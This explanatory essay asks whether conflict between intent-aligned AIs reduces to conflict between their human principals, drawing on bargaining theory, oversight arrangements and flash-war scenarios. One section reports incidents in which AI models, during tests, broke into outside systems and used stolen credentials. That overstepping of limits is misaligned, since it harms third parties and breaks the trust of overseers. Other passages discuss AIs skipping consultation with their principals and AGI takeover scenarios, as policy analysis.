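# Intent-aligned AI and whether AI conflict reduces to conflict between human principals

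## What do intent alignment and AI conflict mean?

An AI system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what the person or institution it works for wants. Suppose two such systems work for different people who both want the same territory or control of the same market. The systems may reach a deal, or they may fight and leave both sides worse off. AI safety researchers disagree about what would cause the fight. According to the reduction claim, conflict between intent-aligned AIs has no important causes beyond those of conflict between the people they serve, so engineers can do little about it except make AIs better at giving advice and carrying out instructions. Opponents reply that once people hand over the bargaining to AIs, the design of those AIs can determine whether they settle or fight.

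Both sides rely on a few terms that sound plainer than they are.

### Principals and what they want

In economics, a principal is someone who delegates a task to an agent. Korinek and Balwit (2022) apply these terms to AI in *Aligned with Whom?*, where the principal is the party on whose behalf an AI acts. They treat firms, universities and governments as having goals when that description is useful, so a ministry can be a principal as well as a person. But a ministry contains factions, so somebody has to decide whose wishes count as the ministry's.

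The standard definition of intent alignment comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018). An AI is aligned with an operator (his word for the principal) when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano used the narrower name "intent alignment", which is better because the definition covers only motives. In his example, an assistant buys apples because it believes the operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned, since it was trying to get what the operator wanted.

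Under Christiano's definition, an aligned AI can make much worse errors than that. It may misunderstand an instruction, miss a harmful side effect, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. More knowledge would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. An aligned AI will also try to judge when to ask the operator, weighing how much the decision matters to them against how annoying the question would be, and it can get that wrong too. Such a mistake is trivial when the decision is about apples, but it could have serious consequences when an AI is negotiating on behalf of a state.

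Alignment researchers pair intent alignment with capability robustness. An agent is capability-robust if it performs well at its own objective, even in circumstances unlike those of its training. On this scheme, an agent with both properties would not take actions that people would judge harmful or catastrophic. The boundary between the two is not always sharp. If an intent-aligned AI unwittingly builds a dangerous successor, its motives were fine, so the failure must be one of capability, but it may be hard to say which capability it lacked.

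Cooperative capability is an agent's ability to avoid conflict that is harmful by its own standards, when avoiding it is rational. Christiano's definition of intent alignment doesn't guarantee this ability. An AI can be devoted to its principal and still negotiate badly, as a devoted lawyer can. Much of the dispute over the reduction claim is about whether AIs capable enough to fight a war will also be capable enough to avoid one, which is an empirical question.

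Intent alignment also doesn't require the principal's aims to be good. Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, where an AI pursues goals consistent with its operator's regardless of the effect on others, from social alignment, where its goals include the welfare of everyone affected. In their example, a man called Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, and it does so. He learns that it is increasing political polarisation but changes nothing. The system is directly aligned with Mark but not socially aligned. Direct alignment is similar to intent alignment but slightly broader, because Korinek and Balwit include competent execution among its challenges. An AI that faithfully serves an aggressor is both directly aligned and intent-aligned.

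### Why anyone fights

In this debate, conflict means damaging action, such as a war or a carried-out threat, where some settlement would usually have left every party better off. Hard bargaining that ends in a deal does not count.

The definition raises a puzzle. Both sides know before a war that fighting will bring losses, so why don't they agree on roughly what the war would have given them and avoid those losses? In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) notes two familiar answers, that leaders may be irrational or that they may enjoy the gains of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. He thinks the second matters a great deal in practice, but he sets both aside to ask whether rational leaders who do weigh the losses could still end up fighting.

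His own example, with dollars changed to units, makes the puzzle exact. Two principals, A and B, dispute a resource worth 100. Each would win a war with probability 0.5, and the war would cost each of them 20. The expected value of war to either one is

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 − 20 = 30.

So neither should accept less than 30, and both would do better with any split strictly between 30/70 and 70/30 than by fighting. These splits make up the bargaining range, the set of settlements that every party prefers to fighting. Fighting would reduce their expected total from 100 to 60.

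Fearon proves the general version. In the model, the resource is scaled to 1, *p* is A's chance of winning, and *c*A and *c*B are the costs of war to each side. If both sides are indifferent to risk, A will refuse any share below *p* − *c*A, and B will refuse to let A have more than *p* + *c*B. The range between those limits has width *c*A + *c*B, which is positive whenever war has any cost. If the parties dislike risk, the range is wider and exists even when war has no costs.

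The proof assumes that there is some true probability of victory, that the parties do not enjoy gambling on war, and that the resource is divisible. The third assumption seems the weakest, because some stakes are hard to divide, such as the Spanish throne, over which France and Prussia fell out in 1870. Fearon grants that indivisible stakes could in principle cause a rational war, but he finds this explanation less compelling than others, since parties can usually pay each other off, link one issue to another or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Political scientists have since argued that indivisibility is really a commitment problem, because a lottery only helps if the loser will honour the result.

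There is nearly always a deal that the parties would prefer to war, so to explain war we have to identify what stops them from finding or keeping it. Fearon mainly points to private information and commitment problems.

**Private information** can lead to war because each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not. Suppose that A and B are each certain of winning. War then looks worth 80 to each, and no division of 100 can give both of them 80. Milder optimism can also rule out a deal. If each puts its own chances at 0.7, each values war at 50, so the only possible deal is an even split, which neither side prefers to war. Above 0.7, no deal is possible. The two sides can't easily solve this by sharing what they know, because a weak party gains by claiming to be strong, so a strong party's honest claim carries little weight. Secrecy can also leave a rival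 overconfident. Fearon cites a historian's suggestion that Russian contempt for the Japanese military before the war of 1904 may have been partly due to deliberate concealment by the Japanese army. Fearon therefore argues that ignorance leads to war only when combined with a reason to mislead.

In a **commitment problem**, both sides can see a deal they would prefer to war, but at least one of them would later have a reason to break it. Suppose A is growing stronger and in a year will have a 0.9 chance of winning a war. The two could split the resource evenly today, but A could reopen the matter next year, before either has used any of it, when war would be worth 70 to A. B could then get at most 30 and might get nothing. Fighting today is worth 30 to B, so B does at least as well by attacking now. A would promise to keep the even split, because 50 is better than the 30 it expects from a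 war today, but B cannot rely on that promise unless something makes it binding. Fearon argues that this problem drives preventive war between rational states. The shift in power alone is not enough to cause it.

Researchers who study conflict between AIs add two more causes.

**Miscoordination.** Suppose A and B know everything relevant about each other, and both can bind themselves. At the same moment, each commits to fighting unless it gets 60. Each demand alone is within the bargaining range, but together they add up to 120, so A and B go to war. The war happens because both made credible commitments, which are promises or threats that others have reason to believe will be carried out even when doing so harms whoever made them. In the previous case, a credible commitment would have solved the problem.

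**Conflict-seeking preferences.** A party may want to see the other lose, or may enjoy the gamble. If each side in the example counts every unit the other ends up with as half a unit lost to itself, war is worth 15 to each (30 minus half of 30), and A needs a share of about 43 for a deal to be worth as much. The bargaining range shrinks from 30–70 to roughly 43–57. If each side minds the other's gains as much as it values its own, the range closes, and no settlement leaves both parties better off by their own preferences. This is why the definition of conflict needs the word "usually".

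The distinction between the causes matters for design. Agents that could show each other verifiable evidence of their strength and make binding agreements would avoid many wars caused by private information or by promises nobody can trust. Those abilities alone would not stop agents from making incompatible demands, and they would do nothing to stop agents that want to fight.

### Endorsed and unendorsed conflict

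Suppose A orders its AI to go to war for the whole resource, and would stand by that order after careful reflection. The war is an endorsed conflict, which means that at least one principal would still approve of it after reflection, even if B abhors it. Now suppose that neither principal wanted a war, but their AIs ended up in one because each committed to a share of 60. Each principal gets an expected 30, instead of the 50 it would have received from an even split. This conflict is unendorsed, which means that it results from decisions that none of the principals would approve of after reflection, judged from the time when they deployed the AIs.

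The real test of the claim that AI conflict reduces to conflict between human principals is conflict that the principals do not endorse. When a principal knowingly wants a war and gets one, the cause is plainly human, and the remedy is to change what that person or government wants.

Under the clause about deployment, a conflict can count as unendorsed even if a principal approves of it when it happens. In one case, A deploys an AI whose design prevents it from making promises that others can check. Months later a commitment problem arises, and given the AI's limits, war is the best option left. A would approve of the war at that point, but the conflict still counts as unendorsed provided that neither principal, reflecting at the time of deployment, would have approved of the choices that led to it. In another case, the AI's influence corrupts A's values until A sincerely favours the war.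 This conflict also counts as unendorsed, because A would not have favoured the war when deploying the AI.

Choosing a bad design is a human mistake, but the resulting conflict can still be "unendorsed". The term means that no principal would have stood behind the conflict, even if humans did much to cause it. A defender of the reduction claim can therefore accept that such wars are possible and classify them as human error. The dispute depends partly on whether that classification is fair when a different design would have prevented the war without changing anyone's aims.

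"After reflection" is vague, as the people who defined unendorsed conflict admit. It doesn't specify how long the principal reflects, with what information, or whether an AI may help, even though the test is partly meant to catch AI influence. A person might reach different conclusions depending on which considerations came up first, and if the principal is a government, it is unclear who does the reflecting. Christiano has a similar difficulty with his own definition, and says that "what H wants" is even more problematic than "trying". The usual workaround is to use only cases that almost any reasonable process of reflection would condemn, such as two AIs throwing away 40 units that neither principal wished to spend. It may remain unclear whether a grim but defensible war of deterrence counts as unendorsed.

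### Do present systems meet the condition?

The reduction claim concerns what would follow if AIs were intent-aligned. A person can accept it while doubting that anyone will ever build such an AI, or reject it while thinking that alignment is nearly solved. Evidence that present systems misbehave shows how far they are from being intent-aligned, but it doesn't count for or against the claim.

Intent alignment does not reliably hold, by developers' own accounts. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model took kinds of unwanted actions that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations, added monitoring of the model's full sequence of actions, and then restored limited access.

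Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed more serious incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In one incident, according to Fortune (2026), a software package ended up on 15 real systems, including a security company's malware scanner, and Claude obtained and used that company's credentials. In another, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the system was not part of the exercise.

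There are reasons not to read too much into this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company was deliberately running the models without their cyber safeguards, and that a third party's misconfigured test environment had let them onto the internet. These conditions differ from ordinary use. But the same post mentions a further case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The safeguards were off there too, but the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

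Anthropic's diagnosis of the three incidents also changed. In July, Fortune reported, the company described them as more of an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August, in a statement quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, it blamed both operational security and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. In September, Anthropic added that it had no warning of misalignment this severe from its pre-release audits, and that finding the most worrying behaviour before release remains hard.

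The change of diagnosis shows how difficult it is to apply Christiano's distinction from the outside. A model that breaks into a stranger's server during a hacking exercise may have misunderstood the limits of the exercise, like an assistant that buys apples for someone who wanted oranges. Or it may have understood the limits and cared more about finishing the task. Only the first explanation is compatible with intent alignment, but the break-in looks much the same in both cases.

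## Why think that conflict between obedient AIs is only human conflict?

Suppose developers overcome these problems, and every AI really does try to do what its principal wants. An AI is then a lot like a lawyer with a client. When two lawyers drag each other through a long and ruinous lawsuit, people usually ask what the clients were quarrelling about, and don't expect to find the cause in the lawyers. The reduction claim applies the same thought to AIs. As an argument, it goes like this:

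1. Each AI pursues the aims of its principal.
2. If the AIs fight, the choice to fight traces back to one or more of the principals.
3. The AIs add no important cause of conflict of their own.
4. Therefore, conflict between the AIs has no important causes beyond those of conflict between their principals.

Premise 1 is the assumption of intent alignment. Premise 2 is ambiguous. If it means only that some principal built the AI or switched it on, it is true of nearly every war that AIs could fight and explains very little. If it means that some principal chose to fight, or would have done so if asked, the claim is much stronger, and a single war that neither principal wanted would be a counterexample.

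The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which comes close to restating the conclusion, so its defenders need independent reasons for it. One is that the private information and commitment problems described in bargaining theory come from the parties' situation. If A will be much stronger next year, B has reason to distrust A's promises whether A sends an ambassador or an AI to make them. A second is that an intent-aligned AI cares about its principal's losses, so it has no motive for a needless war. A third is that an AI clever enough to run a war should be clever enough to see that both sides would do better with a deal.

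The political scientist Allan Dafoe coined the name "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" for a strong version of the argument from competence. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most capable people. The hypothesis is that sufficiently advanced AIs will be extremely good at cooperating with one another. If so, they might do better than premise 3 requires by removing causes of conflict that trouble human negotiators now. But governments may give weapons to earlier, less capable AIs, to which the hypothesis doesn't apply. Being good at finding deals also doesn't help when a principal doesn't want one.

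The word "important" in premise 3 makes the claim easier to defend. A defender can admit that an obedient AI might, through some quirk of design, start a war its principal didn't want, but argue that such wars would be rare or small compared with the ones people start on purpose. The researchers who defined unendorsed conflict expect most of the disagreement to be quantitative, over how likely various conflicts are and how far research aimed specifically at conflict would reduce them.

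### Causes, blame and research

The reduction claim might mean that we can explain why two AIs fought by looking only at what their principals wanted, knew and could credibly promise. It might instead mean that people are to blame for whatever their AIs do. Or it might mean that technical work can reduce conflict only by making AIs better at advising people and carrying out instructions.

People can be responsible for a war even if the causal reading is false. Suppose A's ministry rushes an AI negotiator into service with a fault that makes it treat every counter-offer as an insult, and a war follows. The ministry is to blame because it should have tested the system, but the fault still helped cause the war.

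The claim about research doesn't follow from the claim about causes either. Locks prevent thefts even though thieves cause them. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, mention a military example, the permissive action links that states fit to nuclear weapons so that nobody can fire them without authorisation. An unauthorised launch would have a human cause, but engineers found a way to make one less likely. The links constrain individual officers but would not stop a government that had decided on war.

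Both sides agree that some conflict between AIs would come purely from human motives, as when an overseer orders an AI into a plainly unjustified war. The researchers who defined unendorsed conflict want more technical work on conflict between AIs, but they exclude these cases. The two sides disagree about how much of the danger comes from such cases.

### Christiano against Critch

In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch published an essay on how a world with many AI systems might go wrong, and Christiano argued with him in the comments. In one of Critch's scenarios, companies hand their management over to AI. The automated companies trade mostly with one another and in time form a network that needs nothing from outside. Eventually they use up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and arable land, even though nobody wanted this to happen.

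Christiano asked why an AI that was trying to do what its company's shareholders want would keep building factories while they ran out of water, instead of explaining the situation to the board. Critch replied that the board would already have told the AI to check in less often, because meetings slowed the company down and its rivals had dropped theirs. He saw this as a failure of bargaining, since every board would like the others to slow down but none manages to arrange it. Christiano answered that an AI that keeps its owners happy from day to day, while drifting ever further from what they really want, is a central example of misalignment.

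This dispute is partly about what "aligned" means. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, and in his scenario competition gradually weakens it. By Christiano's standard, the companies' AIs stop being aligned well before the water runs out, so Premise 1 is false of them and the scenario isn't a counterexample to the reduction claim.

They also disagreed about how strong the competition would be. Critch expected companies that care only about growth to crowd out the rest, and thought they might have a large advantage early on. Christiano thought the effect would be extremely slow. He reckoned that if the average saver puts away 99% of their income and you put away 95%, your share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. (If wealth simply grows in proportion to the savings rate, the loss is nearer a third, which helps his case.) On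 his view, looking after people would cost a company so little that competition wouldn't force its AI to stop.

Christiano and Critch disagreed most directly about coordination. Christiano held that coordination among reasonably aligned AIs is very similar to coordination among humans. He concluded that work on how existing people and institutions coordinate is generally more valuable than work in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where researchers train several AIs together by trial and error, or in computational social choice, which studies algorithms for combining people's preferences. Critch thought the problem was qualitatively different for AIs. He partly agreed with Christiano about existing institutions, but thought Christiano might be underestimating how much technical work could help them. He gave the example of smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that carry out agreements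 automatically. This technical idea had given people a new way to cooperate, with or without AIs.

If Critch is right about smart contracts, the research reading is doubtful even if AIs bargain exactly as people do. But Christiano did not defend the strict form of that reading. He agreed that AI could make cooperation easier or harder, partly because of distinctive features of artificial minds, and that an aligned AI isn't automatically good at bargaining. His claim was about which work does more good. Neither man had experiments showing how closely AI bargaining resembles human bargaining, so both relied on judgement.

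Another participant, who mostly sided with Christiano, thought that reasonably good alignment would remove the great majority of the risk in scenarios like Critch's, and that aligned AIs could later do the multi-agent research themselves. But he added that the United States and China might still wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with aligned AIs advising both, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

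### Obedient AIs in rival hands

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd argues that even if technical alignment succeeds, disaster is still frighteningly likely because of what people will tell their AIs to do.

Herd expects the first AGIs to follow orders, because the people in charge of AGI projects like power and an AI that follows instructions is probably easier to build than one with good values of its own. The first group to succeed could try to stop everyone else from building AGI by hacking rival projects and then monitoring the world for new ones. But the attempt could fail or escalate into nuclear war, and the group might not dare to try. If nobody stops the others, AGI spreads, and eventually someone orders their AGI to hide, improve its own intelligence, build weapons in secret and take over. Herd thinks whoever does this first will probably win, and he compares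 the situation to a prisoner's dilemma with many players and only one round.

In a prisoner's dilemma, attacking is better for each player whatever the others do, though everyone would be better off if nobody attacked. Herd's scenario may not always be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose peace is worth 50 to each of two principals, being the only one attacked is worth 0, and a war in which both attack is worth 30. If a successful surprise attack is worth 90, each should attack, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. But a decent principal might be so appalled by what a takeover involves that it values success at only 40. Such a principal prefers peace, and attacks only if it expects the other to. Two principals like this need reassurance about each other, which is much easier to arrange than a change in what they value.

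Herd worries that not everyone will be like this, and that vicious people will order an attack while better people hope for peace. His argument gets stronger as the number of principals grows. If each has an independent 5% chance of being willing to attack, the chance that at least one is willing is about 14% with three principals and about 64% with twenty.

He is less certain than his title suggests. He says he knows of good arguments that the scenario isn't inevitable. He thinks a handful of governments could each have an AGI and survive for a while, as nine nuclear powers have so far, but not indefinitely unless the AGIs find ways to coordinate that no human has thought of. After discussing the essay with readers, he decided that the first groups to control AGI would probably try to stop it spreading, even at some risk. He hopes they will see the danger, declare a moratorium and share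 the benefits widely. He also cites a similar argument by Eli Tyre. That argument depends on AI leading to weapons that favour the attacker or the more intelligent side, and that someone can develop cheaply or in secret, but nobody knows whether future weapons will be like that.

In Herd's story, humans decide to attack and the AIs obey. So the reduction claim could be true without being at all reassuring. It also doesn't imply that people with AIs will fight about as often as people do now. AI could change the balance of power and how much people would lose in a war, and people respond to both.

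### Cheaper wars and sudden shifts in power

In the earlier example, where each side loses 20 by fighting, A and B can settle on anything that gives A between 30 and 70. If machines do most of the fighting and each side's loss falls to 5, war is worth 45 to each, and the bargaining range narrows to 45–55.

When both sides would lose less by fighting, some deal is still better for both than war, but they have less room for error in judging their chances. Suppose the resource is worth 100 and each side thinks its own chance of winning is 0.6. If each would lose 20 by fighting, whoever wins, each values war at 40, and they can still agree on a split. If each would lose only 5, each values war at 55, and no split can satisfy both. In general, if both sides are equally overconfident, a deal is possible only while each puts its own chance of winning no higher than 0.5 plus one side's loss from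 fighting divided by 100, a limit that falls here from 0.7 to 0.55.

AI might encourage this sort of overconfidence too. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could therefore look at the same evidence and disagree about who is stronger. One might also enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its forces.

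Making war less destructive doesn't necessarily make things worse overall. War destroys 40 units in the first case and 10 in the second, so expected losses would rise only if war became more than four times as likely. But this calculation includes only A's and B's losses, and civilians or neighbours may suffer losses that neither principal cares about.

A sudden change in the balance of power brings back the commitment problem. If war again costs each side 20 and AI will soon raise A's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.95, war will be worth 75 to A after the change. A will then accept no less than 75, so B can get at most 25 by waiting. Fighting now is worth 30 to B, so B attacks. If A could give B something else today, worth more than 5 to B and impossible to take back, B would do better to accept it and wait.

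Lower costs of war make this problem much worse. In this model, B gains by attacking now whenever the rise in A's chance of winning, multiplied by 100, exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war. With costs of 20 each, the rise has to exceed 0.4, but with costs of 5 each, it only has to exceed 0.1. If A's chance were about to go from 0.5 to 0.61 and costs were 5 each, B could get at most 44 by waiting and 45 by fighting now. So after automation has lowered the costs of fighting, a shift in power might start a war between two rivals who could previously have stayed at peace through the same shift.

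AI could also make war less likely. Rendall and colleagues mention that rapid growth might make scarcity cause conflict less often. If abundance cut the value of the disputed resource to 50 while war still cost each side 20, war would be worth only 5 to each, and A and B could agree on any split that left each with at least 5. AI might also help states monitor arms control or bind themselves to their promises. Nobody can work out the net effect on war from first principles.

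### Would a state attack to stop a rival's AI?

Much of the work published on this in 2025 and 2026 examines whether a government might attack a rival to stop it from gaining a lead in AGI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). Burdette and Demelash developed a framework for this question at RAND, an American research organisation, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The final version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, puts the probability of war low in absolute terms and finds that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This makes sense because a state with a monopoly has an advantage to lose, and its AGI may give it cheaper and more effective ways to attack.

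Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises the framework in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025). He writes that the risk depends on the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway. It is highest when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Teaching leaders how powerful AI may become could help them prepare, but it could also make them more willing to attack.

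Fearon doubts that AGI would shift power that far between states with nuclear weapons. He makes his case in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. To disarm a nuclear rival, a state would need to destroy the rival's weapons in one strike or stop every missile it fired back, and no one can test such a plan under real conditions. The rival can also use decoys, move its forces at random, keep its systems off the network and find other ways to deliver its warheads. So even a state with an enormous economic and military lead could not invade safely. In the example, A would still lose so much in a war that it could not credibly demand 75, however well its army would do on the battlefield.

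In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on what it can do. A government could attack because it feared a disarming strike, even if no such strike were possible. He also notes that some attacks on AI projects would be so cheap that even a tiny chance of success could make them worth trying. But he doesn't assume that China would want to attack. Its leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then steal the research and rely on putting it to use faster. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

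Mueller assumes that wars don't start by accident and considers the historical evidence for this strong. If he is right, his claim supports the stronger reading of premise 2, that somebody chose to fight. But the evidence comes from wars in which people made the decisions, and Mueller explicitly sets aside the possibility that AI takes control of military forces and starts wars on its own.

Patell and Guest model the decision of a state that fears its rival will soon dominate it but doesn't know whether the rival is restrained or aggressive. If the state attacks now, it suffers the losses of a war. If it waits, it loses nothing to a restrained rival, but an aggressive one will dominate it, which is worse than war. The state should therefore attack only if the probability of domination is greater than the loss from war divided by the loss from domination. If the loss from war is 20 and the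 loss from domination is 100, the threshold is 20%. If the loss from war is only 5, the threshold is 5%.

Promises to behave well don't easily lower that probability, because an aggressive rival also has reason to make them. In Patell and Guest's basic model, a promise binds an aggressive state only if the state would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from domination. The rival's leaders may also change, or become more aggressive as domination becomes achievable.

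But Patell and Guest think real governments will be much less certain than this. A government might doubt that decisive superiority is possible, that its rival is on course to get it, or that the rival would use it to destroy other states. If it gives each of these an even chance, given the earlier ones, the probability of domination is 12.5%, which is below the threshold when war costs 20 but well above it when war costs 5. The size of the lead also matters. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that China has little reason to fear disempowerment if its AI stays nearly as good as America's, even if America reaches superintelligence a week earlier. Patell and Guest report that experts differ dramatically over the likelihood of preventive war, with Burdette and colleagues at the low end, and uncertainty seems right because nobody has seen a race like this before.

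Most proposed remedies try to change what a government would gain or lose by attacking. The RAND framework recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that no single strike could stop a country's progress. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience and put avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, rejects a plan for great powers to enforce limits by threatening to attack one another's AI projects, and prefers mutual restraint and assurance.

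Some of these remedies need technical research. Patell and Guest list several open problems, including how a country could prove to a rival that its AI systems have the properties it claims. A solution could make a preventive war less likely, even if people would have made every decision leading to the war. It would not improve any AI's advice or its ability to carry out instructions.

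## Which decisions about conflict stay with people?

In models of preventive war, a government weighs the odds and gives the order itself. Once it has capable AIs, how much of this it still does itself depends on what it lets them do without asking. In the earlier dispute between A and B over 100 units, each side has even odds of winning and would lose 20 from war, so both prefer any split between 30/70 and 70/30 to fighting. Suppose A is a state, and one of its ministers handles the dispute with the help of an intent-aligned AI.

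### Five ways to divide the work

If the AI only advises, the minister makes every offer and threat herself and decides whether to fight. The AI's design affects only what she believes when she makes these decisions, though that effect can be large. If the AI tells her that A's chance of winning is 0.8 when it is really 0.5, she will think war is worth 60 and turn down an even split.

The minister might instead let the AI negotiate but require it to get her approval for each act. The AI's design then determines which proposals she sees. Suppose B would agree to an even split, but A's AI searches badly and brings back only a deal that gives A 35. The minister should sign, because 35 is better than war, and she may never learn that A could have had 50. Approval also becomes less meaningful as the number of requests grows. An official with 400 requests in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for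 each, and will probably end up trusting the AI.

With a veto, the AI acts unless someone stops it. A veto differs most clearly from an approval requirement when nobody answers. Suppose the AI plans to seize a border post to strengthen A's position, and the minister is asleep. If the AI needs her approval, nothing happens until she wakes up. If she has only a veto, she wakes up to find that A holds the post. She decides which acts to stop, but how much warning she gets and how clearly the AI describes its plans depend on the system's design.

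Under a mandate, the minister sets limits and the AI uses its own judgment within them. She might tell it to get as much as it can, never to settle for less than 40, and to fight if the talks fail. If B's AI has the same instructions, every split from 40/60 to 60/40 is within both mandates. The principals have left the choice among these splits to their AIs, so the AIs' design could determine whether A gets 40 or 60. It could also determine whether there is a deal, since two AIs that both insist on 60 won't agree on any of these splits. But the minister can still change the mandate or call the AI back.

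If the AI cannot be recalled, the minister decides only once, when she deploys it. Suppose both sides then learn that a war would cost each of them 45. War is now worth only 5 to A, so the minister would rather take 20. Under an ordinary mandate she would lower the AI's minimum, but without recall the AI holds out for 40 unless its designers built it to reconsider. A state might choose this arrangement because threats are more believable from an AI that nobody can recall.

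States can also mix these arrangements. State A could let its AI sign any deal within certain limits but require it to ask before attacking anyone. A minister who must approve any attack still might not control whether there is a war, because by the time the AI asks for permission, it may already have rejected the offers that would have made an attack unnecessary.

Military terms cover some of these arrangements. According to the law and policy site Just Security, a "human-in-the-loop" weapon roughly matches what the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous, and a "human-on-the-loop" weapon is closest to its operator-supervised category. These correspond approximately to approval and veto. Under the Pentagon's 2012 definition, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, a fully autonomous weapon can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator" once someone activates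 it. That is a mandate covering only targets, and none of these terms describes who negotiates.

### When asking fails to prevent a war

An intent-aligned AI has a reason to check with the minister, especially before it does something irreversible. The researchers who defined unendorsed conflict treat this as a serious objection to their own worries, and they use a fault tree to work out when the objection would fail. Engineers draw fault trees to trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

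Two things must go wrong before intent-aligned AIs can enter an unendorsed conflict. An AI must either lack some cooperative capability or misunderstand its principal's wishes about bargaining, and consultation must fail to prevent the conflict. If A's AI bargains badly but consults the minister before attacking, she can accept the even split herself.

The AI might misunderstand how bad the minister thinks a war would be. Suppose she puts A's loss at 20 because she cares about civilians, but the AI counts only equipment and puts it at 5. It will value war at 45 and reject an offer of 40 that she would have taken. The AI might also misjudge how she would want to think the problem through, such as whether she would talk to allies before answering a threat.

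An unwanted war requires both failures, so the risk is small if they are independent. If an AI makes a dangerous bargaining mistake in 10% of disputes, and consultation misses 10% of those mistakes, 1% of disputes end in an unwanted war. But the failures may well be correlated. An AI that has misread the minister will rely on the same misreading when it decides whether to ask her, and a fast-moving crisis causes mistakes while leaving less time to catch them. If consultation missed half the mistakes, 5% of disputes would end in an unwanted war.

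The researchers list six ways in which consultation can fail:

- The principal is absent.
- There is no time to ask.
- The AI wrongly believes that it doesn't need to ask.
- The AI's influence has corrupted the principal's values, so asking produces a bad answer.
- The principal has deliberately given up its say to gain an advantage in bargaining.
- An earlier choice of design has locked the AI into a position where war really is the best option left.

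A principal may be **absent** because an enemy has killed its leaders or cut its communications, which enemies have good reason to do early in a war. Governments had this problem long before AI. Each British prime minister writes letters telling the commanders of the country's nuclear-armed submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. An AI would need similar instructions, and its designers would have to decide what it does in situations the instructions don't cover. If it stopped fighting whenever it lost contact, B could disarm A by jamming its radios. A will therefore be tempted to let the AI keep fighting, even though something as minor as a broken cable could then remove people from the decision.

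An overconfident AI can fail to consult its principal, A, even when she is available. Suppose the AI is about to reject an even split, and A would lose 20 if that isn't what she wants. Asking her would mean a loss of 1 from delay and annoyance, so the AI should ask if its chance of being wrong is above 5%. If it puts that chance at 2%, it expects a loss of only 0.4 from going ahead, so it doesn't ask. But if it is really wrong 20% of the time, the average loss from going ahead is 4.

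The obvious remedy is a rule that the AI must always ask before certain acts, however sure it is, but this works only if the AI recognises those acts. It may consider moving ships routine when B will see it as the start of an invasion. An AI could also convince itself that it need not ask through motivated reasoning, which Anthropic blamed for some of the break-ins by its models.

### Is there time to ask?

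*Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that because people want incompatible things, AIs that are faithful to them will have incompatible intentions, and will act far too quickly for any existing human process to resolve the conflict. It adds that no AI can resolve the conflict for people, because those affected have to endorse the process and respect the outcome.

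An intent-aligned AI that can act within a second will still wait if its principal wants it to. So the argument that AI speed takes decisions about conflict away from people needs a reason why principals would not want to wait, or would find out too late that they should have.

A "flash war" might break out without anyone wanting it. The term, which the defence analyst Paul Scharre helped to popularise, means a war that automated systems start or escalate by reacting to one another faster than people can intervene. It comes from the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and then recovered most of their losses within about half an hour. US regulators later reported that a large trader had set a program to sell about $4 billion of stock-index futures at a rate that depended on trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders passed the contracts back and forth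 among themselves, which raised the volume, so the program sold even faster. Others dispute how much the program mattered, but nobody seems to have wanted the crash.

In the military version, A's AI moves drones forward to guard against a surprise attack. B's AI interprets this as preparation for a surprise attack and disperses its missile launchers. A's AI sees the launchers moving, and one side fires before either minister has called the other.

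The flash crash also suggests a remedy. Futures prices stopped falling after the exchange's safeguards halted trading for five seconds, and regulators later introduced automatic pauses for individual shares. A and B could have their AIs wait an hour before any attack, or limit how many weapons the AIs may use without approval. Capable AIs should also do better than the selling program of 2010, which ignored even the price it was getting. They might recognise the spiral and agree on a pause within milliseconds. As the fault tree implies, a shortage of time can lead to a flash war between intent-aligned AIs only if they also bargain badly or misunderstand their principals.

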